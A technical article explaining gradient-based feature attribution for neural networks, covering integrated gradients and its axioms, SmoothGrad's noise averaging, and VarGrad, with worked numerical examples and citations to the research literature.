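# SmoothGrad, VarGrad, GradientSHAP, Blur IG and Guided IG: gradient attribution with noise averaging and alternative paths

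## Gradients, integrated gradients and the axioms

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a patient's record, a score for its part in that prediction. Gradient attribution computes these scores from the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. Neural networks suit this approach because the software that trains them already computes derivatives. The best-known gradient method, integrated gradients (IG), adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained. SmoothGrad, VarGrad, GradientSHAP, Blur IG and Guided IG all start from the plain gradient or from IG, and change either the points at which they evaluate the gradient or what they do with the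 resulting values.

Attribution scores can expose faults in a model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on a network that classified questions by the type of answer they call for. They found that the name "charles" triggered the answer type "yes or no". In a chemistry network, they noticed that several atoms of one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours, and traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

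### The gradient as a saliency map

The argument for using the gradient is an analogy with linear models. If a score equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the weight wᵢ measures how strongly feature i affects the score. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given input, its first-order Taylor expansion is a linear approximation whose weights are the derivatives of the score at that input.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) displayed the gradient as a picture, which they called a saliency map. For a given image and class, they computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, took its absolute value and, in colour images, kept the largest value among the colour channels. The map is bright where a small change to a pixel would change the score most, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. (The term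 now covers any picture of pixel attributions, from any method.) Their network was trained only on image labels, without object locations. Boxes derived from its saliency maps still located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did have location information. The gradient of an image classifier of that period therefore gave rough information about which pixels mattered.

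A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, though, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a tiny network that shows the trouble. It has one input and one ReLU, the common unit that outputs max(0, z):

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so the model's only feature gets a gradient score of 0 even though it accounts for the whole output.

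### Integrated gradients

IG avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of the features. People assign blame in much the same way, Sundararajan and colleagues argue: to call something a cause is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Their baseline for images was a black picture, and for text a vector of zeros. With F for the network's output, the score of feature i is

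IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral averages the derivative along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input.

In the one-ReLU network, take x = 2 and x′ = 0. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so IG gives 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in output, f(2) − f(0).

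For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each point needs one gradient call. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 calls usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The number needed depends on the function. In the one-ReLU example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993, counting the slope at ReLU's corner as zero, as software usually does. One can check the approximation by comparing the sum of all feature scores with F(x) − F(x′), and raise m if the gap is large.

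### Six axioms

It is hard to test whether an attribution is correct. One test is to scramble the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the attribution lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. But networks also use context, and in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly IG also highlighted the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that separated the faults of a model from those of the attribution method, so they turned to axioms, which are properties one can require of a method before testing it on any image. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) later restated the six axioms in exact form in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. In the table, Aᵢ is the score of feature i at input x with baseline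 x′.

| Axiom | Requirement | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0. | In the one-ReLU network IG gives 1 and passes; the gradient gives 0 and fails. |
| Dummy, or sensitivity(b) | If F does not depend on feature i, then Aᵢ = 0. | For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², feature 2 scores 0. |
| Implementation invariance | If two networks have equal outputs for every input, their attributions are equal. | Coding 2x as x + x changes no score. |
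| Completeness | The scores Aᵢ of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′). | If a model prices a policy at 500 and the baseline at 300, the scores sum to 200. |
| Linearity | The attribution of aF₁ + bF₂ is a times that of F₁ plus b times that of F₂. | If a model averages two networks, each feature's score is the average of its two scores. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ. | For sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features score the same. |

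Implementation invariance looks too obvious to be worth stating, yet some well-known methods break it. Consider these two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Their inner parts differ when x₁ is below 1, but both outputs are 0 there, so the two networks compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer under their own rules, give the two networks different scores because they replace derivatives with finite differences. The chain rule makes gradients independent of a network's internal wiring, but it does not hold for finite differences in general.

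Completeness and sensitivity(a) overlap. If only one feature differs between baseline and input, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ sets IG's score for every other feature to zero. By completeness, the feature that changed then receives the entire change in output as its score, so IG also satisfies sensitivity(a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness alone would not be enough, because a method's scores could sum to the correct total while crediting a feature that did not change.

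### Why the scores add up, and why the path matters

Completeness follows from ordinary calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) is the integral of g′(α) from 0 to 1. The chain rule splits that derivative by feature:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating each term separately gives IG₁, IG₂ and so on, and their sum is the change in output.

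Nothing here requires a straight line. Let γ(α) be any continuous, piecewise smooth curve with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path integral for feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the speed at which feature i changes along the curve. Summed over all features, this is the line integral of the gradient, and the fundamental theorem for line integrals puts it at F(x) − F(x′) for every curve with those endpoints. A hiker who climbs from a valley to a summit gains the same height by any trail, while the share gained walking north rather than east depends on the trail. ReLU networks have corners where the derivative does not exist, but a path that crosses them only at isolated points loses nothing, since single points add nothing to an integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, also showed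 that IG scores for ReLU networks coincide with those for approximations built from softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

A path method is any attribution of this form whose curve depends on x and x′ but not on the model. If the curve also depends on the model, the method is an adaptive path method. Both satisfy completeness.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ shows how much attributions can depend on the path. Its derivative is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the diagonal (α, α), both derivatives equal α, so each feature scores ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5. If x₂ rises first, x₁ is still 0, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is 0 and feature 2 scores 0. When x₁ then rises, x₂ is already 1, so feature 1 scores 1. The attribution for this path is (1, 0), and the opposite order gives (0, 1).

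All three attributions are complete, but only the diagonal one gives equal credit to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Sundararajan and colleagues use this symmetry to argue for the straight line, though Lundstrom and colleagues have since shown that the accompanying uniqueness claim is false as stated. Averaging the attributions over every order in which the features could change also restores symmetry, and gives the Shapley value of game theory. This average agrees with IG for x₁x₂, but not for min(x₁, x₂) from (0, 0) to (1, 3). There, IG assigns the whole change to x₁, because the smaller value determines the minimum, while the average over orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

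### Four separate problems

The later methods address four complaints about the gradient or IG. The complaints are easy to confuse because the problems they describe can all make a saliency map look wrong.

Gradient noise is the rapid change of the gradient between inputs that look the same to a person. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) added random noise to an image with a standard deviation of 0.01, too little for anyone to see. They then moved in small steps from the original image to the noisy one and recorded the derivative with respect to one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. Training does not encourage derivatives to vary smoothly, and in a ReLU network they jump wherever a unit switches on or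 off. This may be why maps of raw gradients look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues also allow that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful. Gradient noise can also affect IG by accumulating along the path.

Saturation is close to the opposite condition, in which an important feature has a gradient near zero because the output has flattened out. The one-ReLU network is an extreme case. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a smooth example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 while its gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Large image classifiers have also saturated. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* traced the output of Inception V4, a classifier of the late 2010s, along a line from a baseline image to a photograph, and the output for the correct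 class rose early and then barely moved. Averaging over a small neighbourhood could calm a noisy gradient, but it would not help at x = 2 in the one-ReLU network, where the derivative is 0 at every point within a distance of 1. IG helps because its path includes the stretch where the output was still rising. It does not entirely remove the effect of saturation, though. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that, on Inception-v3, noisier gradients from the saturated stretch often dominate the total.

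IG scores depend on the baseline because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, however much it contributes to the prediction. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where IG leaves out the black parts of the animal. With a baseline of another uniform colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead. The article also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar of 0, who would be in mortal danger. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar would score zero in the attribution for the model's warning.

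The baseline can also change the scores of features that do differ from it. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the attribution changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). They do not count this as an error because each baseline defines a different comparison. That seems right, but the user still has to decide which comparison they want. Sundararajan and colleagues advise a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. The second condition matters because an imperceptible alteration to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and an attribution computed from that baseline could then carry traces of the alteration.

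Off-manifold inputs are unlike the data the model was trained on. The name comes from picturing realistic inputs as a thin surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. A path between two points on that surface can still leave it. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. The model has to extrapolate on such inputs, and its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real data. The problem is clearest when intermediate values have no meaning. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that straight-line IG on genetic data passes through configurations with no empirical support, and that rounding each value to a valid genotype still leaves a combination that does not occur in the data.

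Which path is safer depends on the data. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real inputs, they are also equal at every point on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but not along the route through (0, 1). Images have no such simple rule, and looking at the intermediate images cannot establish that a path stays on the data manifold. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) observes that a strict claim of this kind would need a definition of the manifold and a guarantee that every point of the path lies on it.

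## SmoothGrad: averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad addresses noise in the gradient, which makes the derivative at any single image partly accidental. Smilkov and colleagues proposed replacing that derivative with the average gradient over nearby images. Computing this average exactly is intractable in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so they estimate it from random samples.

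### The algorithm and its first test

The method adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, computes the gradient at the noisy image, and repeats this with fresh noise. The score of feature i is the average of n such gradients:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n, with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad doesn't change the network. It requires n gradient calls, so SmoothGrad with 50 samples takes about as much computation as IG with 50 steps.

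Smilkov and colleagues chose σ and n by looking at maps from Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They expressed σ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. A σ of 10% to 20% gave the best balance between a sharp map and one that keeps the structure of the image, although the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. Other fields have since adopted similar settings. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 samples and a σ of 0.1.

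If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recommended σ is 0.1 to 0.2, which makes the noisy copies look grainy. This is much more noise than the invisible 0.01 in the demonstration that motivated the method. The demonstration supports averaging over images that look identical, but in practice SmoothGrad averages over a much larger region.

Smilkov and colleagues evaluated SmoothGrad visually. In a random sample of 200 images, they found its maps consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient or IG, meaning that the bright pixels lay on the object and not on the background. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the ReLUs, gave sharper maps but failed on some images, especially those with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. In images with two recognisable objects, SmoothGrad also seemed better than the other methods at separating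 the evidence for each class.

A saliency map's appearance depends partly on how it is drawn. A few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the picture would look black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile. For ImageNet they also showed absolute values, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. For MNIST, the sign is informative because the handwritten digits are always white on black. They considered the quantitative evaluation of saliency maps an unsolved problem. Later researchers devised stricter tests based on retraining the network or randomising its weights.

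### The gradient of a smoothed model

There is an exact account of what the average estimates. Define a smoothed model whose output at x is the original model's average output over noisy copies of x:

F_σ(x) = E[F(x + ε)] = ∫ F(x + t) p(t) dt

where p is the density of the Gaussian noise. This integral is the convolution of F with a Gaussian, the same operation that blurs a photograph, except that it blurs the model's output as a function of its input and leaves the image alone. Since p does not depend on x, one can differentiate inside the integral:

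∂F_σ/∂xᵢ (x) = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + t) p(t) dt = E[∂F/∂xᵢ (x + ε)]

SmoothGrad's sample average estimates the right-hand side. The derivative and integral can be exchanged if the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial, as Sarpong and Commey specify. ReLU networks meet this condition, and their corners don't affect the result because a random sample almost never lands exactly on one. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) derive the same identity and prove that the sample average is unbiased and converges to the smoothed gradient as n grows.

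A function of one variable shows the effect. Let

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

The output f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) follows the line y = x with a ripple of height 0.1. Its derivative, 1 + 5 cos(50x), ranges from −4 to 6, so at some inputs the gradient has the wrong sign for a feature that raises the output overall. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ multiplies a wave of frequency ω by e^(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.05 and ω = 50, this factor is about 0.044, and the smoothed gradient becomes 1 + 0.22 cos(50x), which ranges from about 0.78 to 1.22.

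Fifty samples are too few for that precision. The individual gradients have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the average of 50 has a standard error of 3.5/√50, or roughly 0.5, which is more than twice the ripple that remains after smoothing. A typical run will give the correct sign but only a rough size.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, analyse this error for averaged attributions in general. It shrinks as 1/√n, so doubling the samples from 50 to 100 removes only 29% of it, and reaching a standard error of 0.05 in the example would take 5,000 samples. Maps probably seem to stop changing after 50 samples partly because this slow rate makes each further improvement too small to see, even though the average has not converged.

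Binder and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to state how many samples guarantee an error below t with probability 1 − δ:

n = ½ × (range of the gradient)² × ln(2/δ) / t²

In the example, the gradient has a range of 10, so 738 samples guarantee an error below 0.5 with 95% probability. This guarantee is conservative, and about 190 samples would be enough under a normal approximation. In a real network, the range depends on the size of the weights, so no single n suits every model.

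The identity holds only for the average of signed gradients. Taking absolute values before averaging gives about 3.2 in the example, although the underlying slope is 1. It also gives about 3.2 for the ripple alone, 0.1 sin(50x), whose average signed gradient is close to 0. Averaged absolute values measure how steep the function is, even where its rises and falls cancel out. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with the absolute values inside the average and point out that this is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The original formula averages signed gradients, and taking the absolute value afterwards, for display, loses only the sign. Anyone using a library version should check the order of the two steps.

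### Choosing σ

A larger σ gives a smoother map, but it also changes which properties of the model the map reflects. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse this effect in terms of frequencies in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Frequency here means how quickly the model's output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the detail in the image is. Differentiation multiplies each frequency component by its frequency, which amplifies the high frequencies and may explain why raw gradient maps look scattered. Adding noise suppresses high frequencies, so the two operations together act as a band-pass filter, which keeps a middle band of frequencies and weakens those on either side.

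For the signed average, a wave of height A and frequency ω contributes a slope of up to Aω × e^(−σ²ω²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ. The choice of σ can therefore reverse a ranking. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 0.1 sin(20x₂)

at the input (0, 0). The raw gradient is (5, 2), which puts feature 1 ahead. With σ = 0.05 the smoothed gradient is about (0.22, 1.21), which puts feature 2 far ahead. Neither is a mistake, since feature 1 has the stronger effect over very small changes and feature 2 over larger ones.

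Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that such contradictions can occur when SmoothGrad averages squared gradients, and show that maps from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, change markedly with σ. They warn against adjusting σ until the map shows what the user expected. Instead, they propose choosing the σ at which the filter best matches the model's mix of frequencies. This removes the user's discretion, but they note that it maximises the information extracted whether or not a person would find it relevant. A simpler precaution is to report the maps for several values of σ and trust only the features that appear in all of them.

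### Noise and saturation

Smoothing helps with saturation only if some noisy copies land where the function's gradient is nonzero. In the one-ReLU network, the derivative is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. The smoothed gradient at x = 2 therefore equals the probability that a noisy copy falls below 1.

| σ | Smoothed gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.16 |

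With σ = 0.3, about 98% of runs with 50 samples would return exactly 0, because no sample would reach the slope. With σ = 1, the feature gets a visible score, but only because the noise is as large as the distance to the slope. Noise that large would also blur any smaller details of the function. IG gives the feature a score of 1.

### Which axioms survive, and what happens when IG is the method averaged

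SmoothGrad keeps linearity because differentiation and averaging are linear, so the smoothed gradient of aF₁ + bF₂ is a times that of F₁ plus b times that of F₂. It still satisfies the dummy axiom, because a feature that doesn't affect the function's output has a derivative of 0 at every noisy copy. It also keeps implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient at every noisy copy. Two runs on the same network will still differ if they draw different noise, so a comparison between networks should use the same draws.

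SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness. For F(x₁) = 3x₁, the output changes by 6 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but SmoothGrad gives 3 at every input. Multiplying by the feature's change from the baseline restores completeness for linear functions but for few others. In the one-ReLU network with σ = 1, the product is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, while completeness requires 1.

SmoothGrad can also violate Sensitivity(a). For f(x) = x², with an input of 0 and a baseline of 1, the outputs are 0 and 1, but the derivative at a copy with noise ε is 2ε, which averages to 0. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that when the noise is symmetric around the input, the signed average is unaffected by any part of the function that is also symmetric around it. This is one of their reasons for preferring squared gradients.

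One can apply the same averaging to other attribution methods. Smilkov and colleagues tried it on IG and on guided backpropagation, and judged the maps of both more coherent afterwards. For IG, completeness survives in altered form. Keep the baseline x′ fixed and compute IG for the noisy input x + ε. The scores sum to F(x + ε) − F(x′), so their averages satisfy

Σᵢ E[IGᵢ(x + ε)] = E[F(x + ε)] − F(x′)

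The scores sum to the expected output on noisy inputs minus the output at the baseline. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9, its noisy copies an average of 0.6 and the baseline 0, the scores sum to 0.6. More integration steps will not close the gap between 0.6 and 0.9, although a user who expects 0.9 may suspect an integration error.

This combination handles saturation much better in the one-ReLU network. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the averaged IG score is 1.00 for σ = 0.3 and 0.92 for σ = 1, compared with 0.0004 and 0.16 for the smoothed gradient alone. The improvement comes from the integration path, and the noise slightly lowers the score.

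Adding the same noise to the baseline and the input shifts the whole path by that noise. The average is then exactly the IG of the smoothed model, so its scores sum to F_σ(x) − F_σ(x′). If the baseline stays fixed, the noise shrinks to zero along the path towards the baseline, and the average is not the IG of the smoothed model.

The combination takes a lot of computation. With 50 noisy copies and 20 to 300 gradient calls per copy, one explanation needs 1,000 to 15,000 calls. Some researchers also call the combination "SmoothGrad", so it is easy to confuse with plain SmoothGrad. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which applies attribution to language models, uses the name for IG averaged over noisy inputs, computed with the software library Captum. Unlike plain SmoothGrad scores, these scores approximately satisfy the equation above.

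### How far the noise moves an image

Noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. With values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, a mid-grey value leaves the range about 1% of the time, but a black or white value leaves it half the time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, counted out-of-range pixels on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 samples each and noise at 20% of the range. Every image had out-of-range samples, and on average 12.62% of the pixels in a sample were out of range. Taking more samples does not help, because the average converges to a value that still includes gradients at out-of-range inputs.

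AdaptGrad instead gives each pixel value its own σ, proportional to the value's distance from the nearer end of the range. At the recommended setting, σᵢ is that distance divided by about 2.24, so a value of 0.5 gets a σ of 0.22 and a value of 0.1 gets 0.045. At most 2.5% of the samples for any value fall outside the range. But a value at either end of the range gets no added noise, so AdaptGrad returns the raw, noisy gradient for a drawing in pure black and white.

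In tests by Zhou and colleagues on three image classifiers, AdaptGrad's maps were sparser than SmoothGrad's, meaning that fewer pixels held most of the attribution. On VGG16, an older classifier, the sparseness score was 0.542 for the raw gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. Sparse maps are easier to read but can still highlight the wrong pixels, and Zhou and colleagues concede that metrics like sparseness assess an explanation only indirectly.

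A noisy image can be unrealistic even when every value is in range. A 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If each receives noise with σ = 0.15, the length of the noise vector is close to 0.15 × √150,528, or about 58, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Nearly all the samples therefore lie in a thin shell around the original image, and a classifier trained on clean photographs has seen few images of that kind. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting models, lists errors on such off-manifold inputs among the known weaknesses of SmoothGrad.

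That study also raises the concern that averaging pixel by pixel assumes noise changes an attribution's strength but not its position. In attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, noise can also distort the map spatially. If a bright spot appears in a slightly different position in the map for each noisy copy, averaging will smear it.

The geometry also limits how much noise can help with saturation in images. The noise vector has a length of 58, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only 0.15, while a uniform mid-grey image is 194 away from black. If the output flattens early on the line from black to the image that IG follows, as it did in the Inception V4 example, noise barely moves the image along that line. The noise may still lower the output in other ways, such as by damaging an object's texture.

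### Does smoothing explain a different model?

SmoothGrad's score is the gradient of F_σ, by the convolution identity, but the model that made the prediction is F. If the scattered bright pixels of the raw gradient reflect how F decides, smoothing removes true information and produces a map that looks better but describes a different function. Whether they do remains an open question. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps, calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from limits of the attribution method.

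The objection does not apply to some systems. Randomized smoothing, a defence against malicious inputs, classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results, so the model in use is the smoothed one. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) relied on this connection when it used SmoothGrad on a ResNet-50 in place of the saliency map of the smoothed model.

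For ordinary models, the best theoretical reply is that SmoothGrad's score also describes F itself. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with LIME, which perturbs an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The paper uses C-LIME, a continuous version that adds Gaussian noise and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. With enough samples, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give identical scores.

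The proof in one dimension takes a few lines. The Gaussian density satisfies p′(t) = −(t/σ²) p(t). Integration by parts then moves the derivative from F to p:

E[F′(x + ε)] = −∫ F(x + t) p′(t) dt = (1/σ²) × E[ε F(x + ε)]

Since ε has mean 0, the last expression is the covariance of the noise and the output divided by the variance of the noise, which is the formula for the slope of a least-squares line. In the one-ReLU network with σ = 1, the score of 0.16 is therefore the slope of the line that best fits the original network's outputs around x = 2. The smoothed gradient is a valid measure of F's linear trend across the noisy copies, which is different from F's response to a tiny change in the input. For large images, it describes how F behaves on grainy pictures.

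Agarwal and colleagues checked the equivalence on simulated data, the accounts of Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, and online shopping records. The two methods' scores nearly coincided after about 100 samples. The networks were small, with 10 units per hidden layer and at most 15 input features, so the result is weak evidence of how many samples an image classifier needs.

One can also measure whether smoothing makes an explanation less accurate for the original model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) did so on MNIST using infidelity, the error in predicting from the attributions how the model's output responds to perturbations. As the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity first fell and then rose, while the explanation became steadily more stable. Moderate smoothing therefore made the explanation more accurate for the original model, and further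 smoothing made it less accurate. This is better evidence than the look of the maps, but it comes from small images of digits and depends on which perturbations are counted.

Stability matters because an attacker can alter an image imperceptibly in a way that changes the saliency map but not the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that smoothing limits this. If the gradient of F never exceeds length G, the smoothed gradient changes by at most a constant times G/σ per unit of movement in the input. In the rippled example, moving x by 0.063 can change the raw gradient from 6 to −4, but changes the exact smoothed gradient only from 1.22 to 0.78. The bound applies to the exact average, and averaging a small sample adds error. Replacing each ReLU with softplus has a similar effect. It is identical to SmoothGrad only for a single unit with logistic instead of Gaussian noise, although *Building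 Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the two as identical. The paper also credits the replacement with partial protection against attacks.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, went further and certified individual pixels. An earlier certificate for a variant of SmoothGrad, published by Levine and colleagues in 2019, had guaranteed only a minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack. The new procedure works with any attribution method:

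1. Compute the attribution map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if its label is the same in more than a fraction τ of noisy copies, using a statistical test to allow for the limited sample. Otherwise abstain.

A certified pixel keeps its label in the smoothed map under any change to the image shorter than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10, much smaller than the noise vector's length of 58. A change of length 0.10 spread evenly over the image would alter each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255.

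Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer. On ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels for the raw gradient or IG with attributions computed at the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records the output, did far better. So although averaging yields a smooth map, pixel rankings in the individual maps often vary too much to guarantee anything about any one pixel.

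A certificate guarantees that a map is stable, but the map can still be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues instead took gradients at the final layer of ResNet-18, most pixels passed certification, but the maps were nearly constant grid patterns that located the object no better than chance.

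## VarGrad: the variance of the gradient under noise

VarGrad scores each feature by the variance of its gradient across many noisy copies of an input, whereas SmoothGrad uses the mean. A feature therefore scores highly if its gradient changes a lot when the input changes a little.

### Definition and relation to squared SmoothGrad

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, introduced VarGrad as a "variance analog" of SmoothGrad. They credited Jaime Smith with the idea but did not explain why a variance should indicate importance. Write gᵢ for the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ and SGᵢ for the SmoothGrad score. With the same n noisy copies that SmoothGrad uses,

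VGᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)² − SGᵢ(x)², for k = 1, …, n

The VarGrad score is the average of the squared gradients minus the square of the average gradient. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. VarGrad needs no gradient calls beyond SmoothGrad's, so a single run can produce both. *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) describes an unrelated method of the same name, a gradient estimator for variational inference, which is a way of approximating probability distributions.

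The first term of the formula is a method in its own right, squared SmoothGrad. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, described it as an unpublished variant that was nevertheless the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. Anyone who ran that code with its default settings therefore got a different method from the published one. Rearranging the formula gives

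squared SmoothGrad = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

Squared SmoothGrad thus mixes the size of the average gradient with the gradient's variation, so a high score could come from either.

### An example with two features

Take F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂² at the input (1, 1), with σ = 0.1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 everywhere. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₂, so at a noisy copy of the input it equals 1 + ε, where ε is the noise added to x₂. This derivative has mean 1 and variance 0.01.

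| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0.01 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 9 | 1.01 |

The output rises by 3.5 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and feature 1 accounts for 3 of that. VarGrad still gives feature 1 a score of zero because the gradient with respect to it never changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear model equals its weights at every input, so SmoothGrad returns the weights. VarGrad therefore gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero, however large its weight.

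The table gives exact averages. A variance takes more samples to estimate than a mean. With 50 noisy copies, the standard error for feature 2 is about 1.4% of the SmoothGrad score but 20% of the VarGrad score. With 15 copies, the number Hooker and colleagues used, the standard error is nearly 40% of the VarGrad score.

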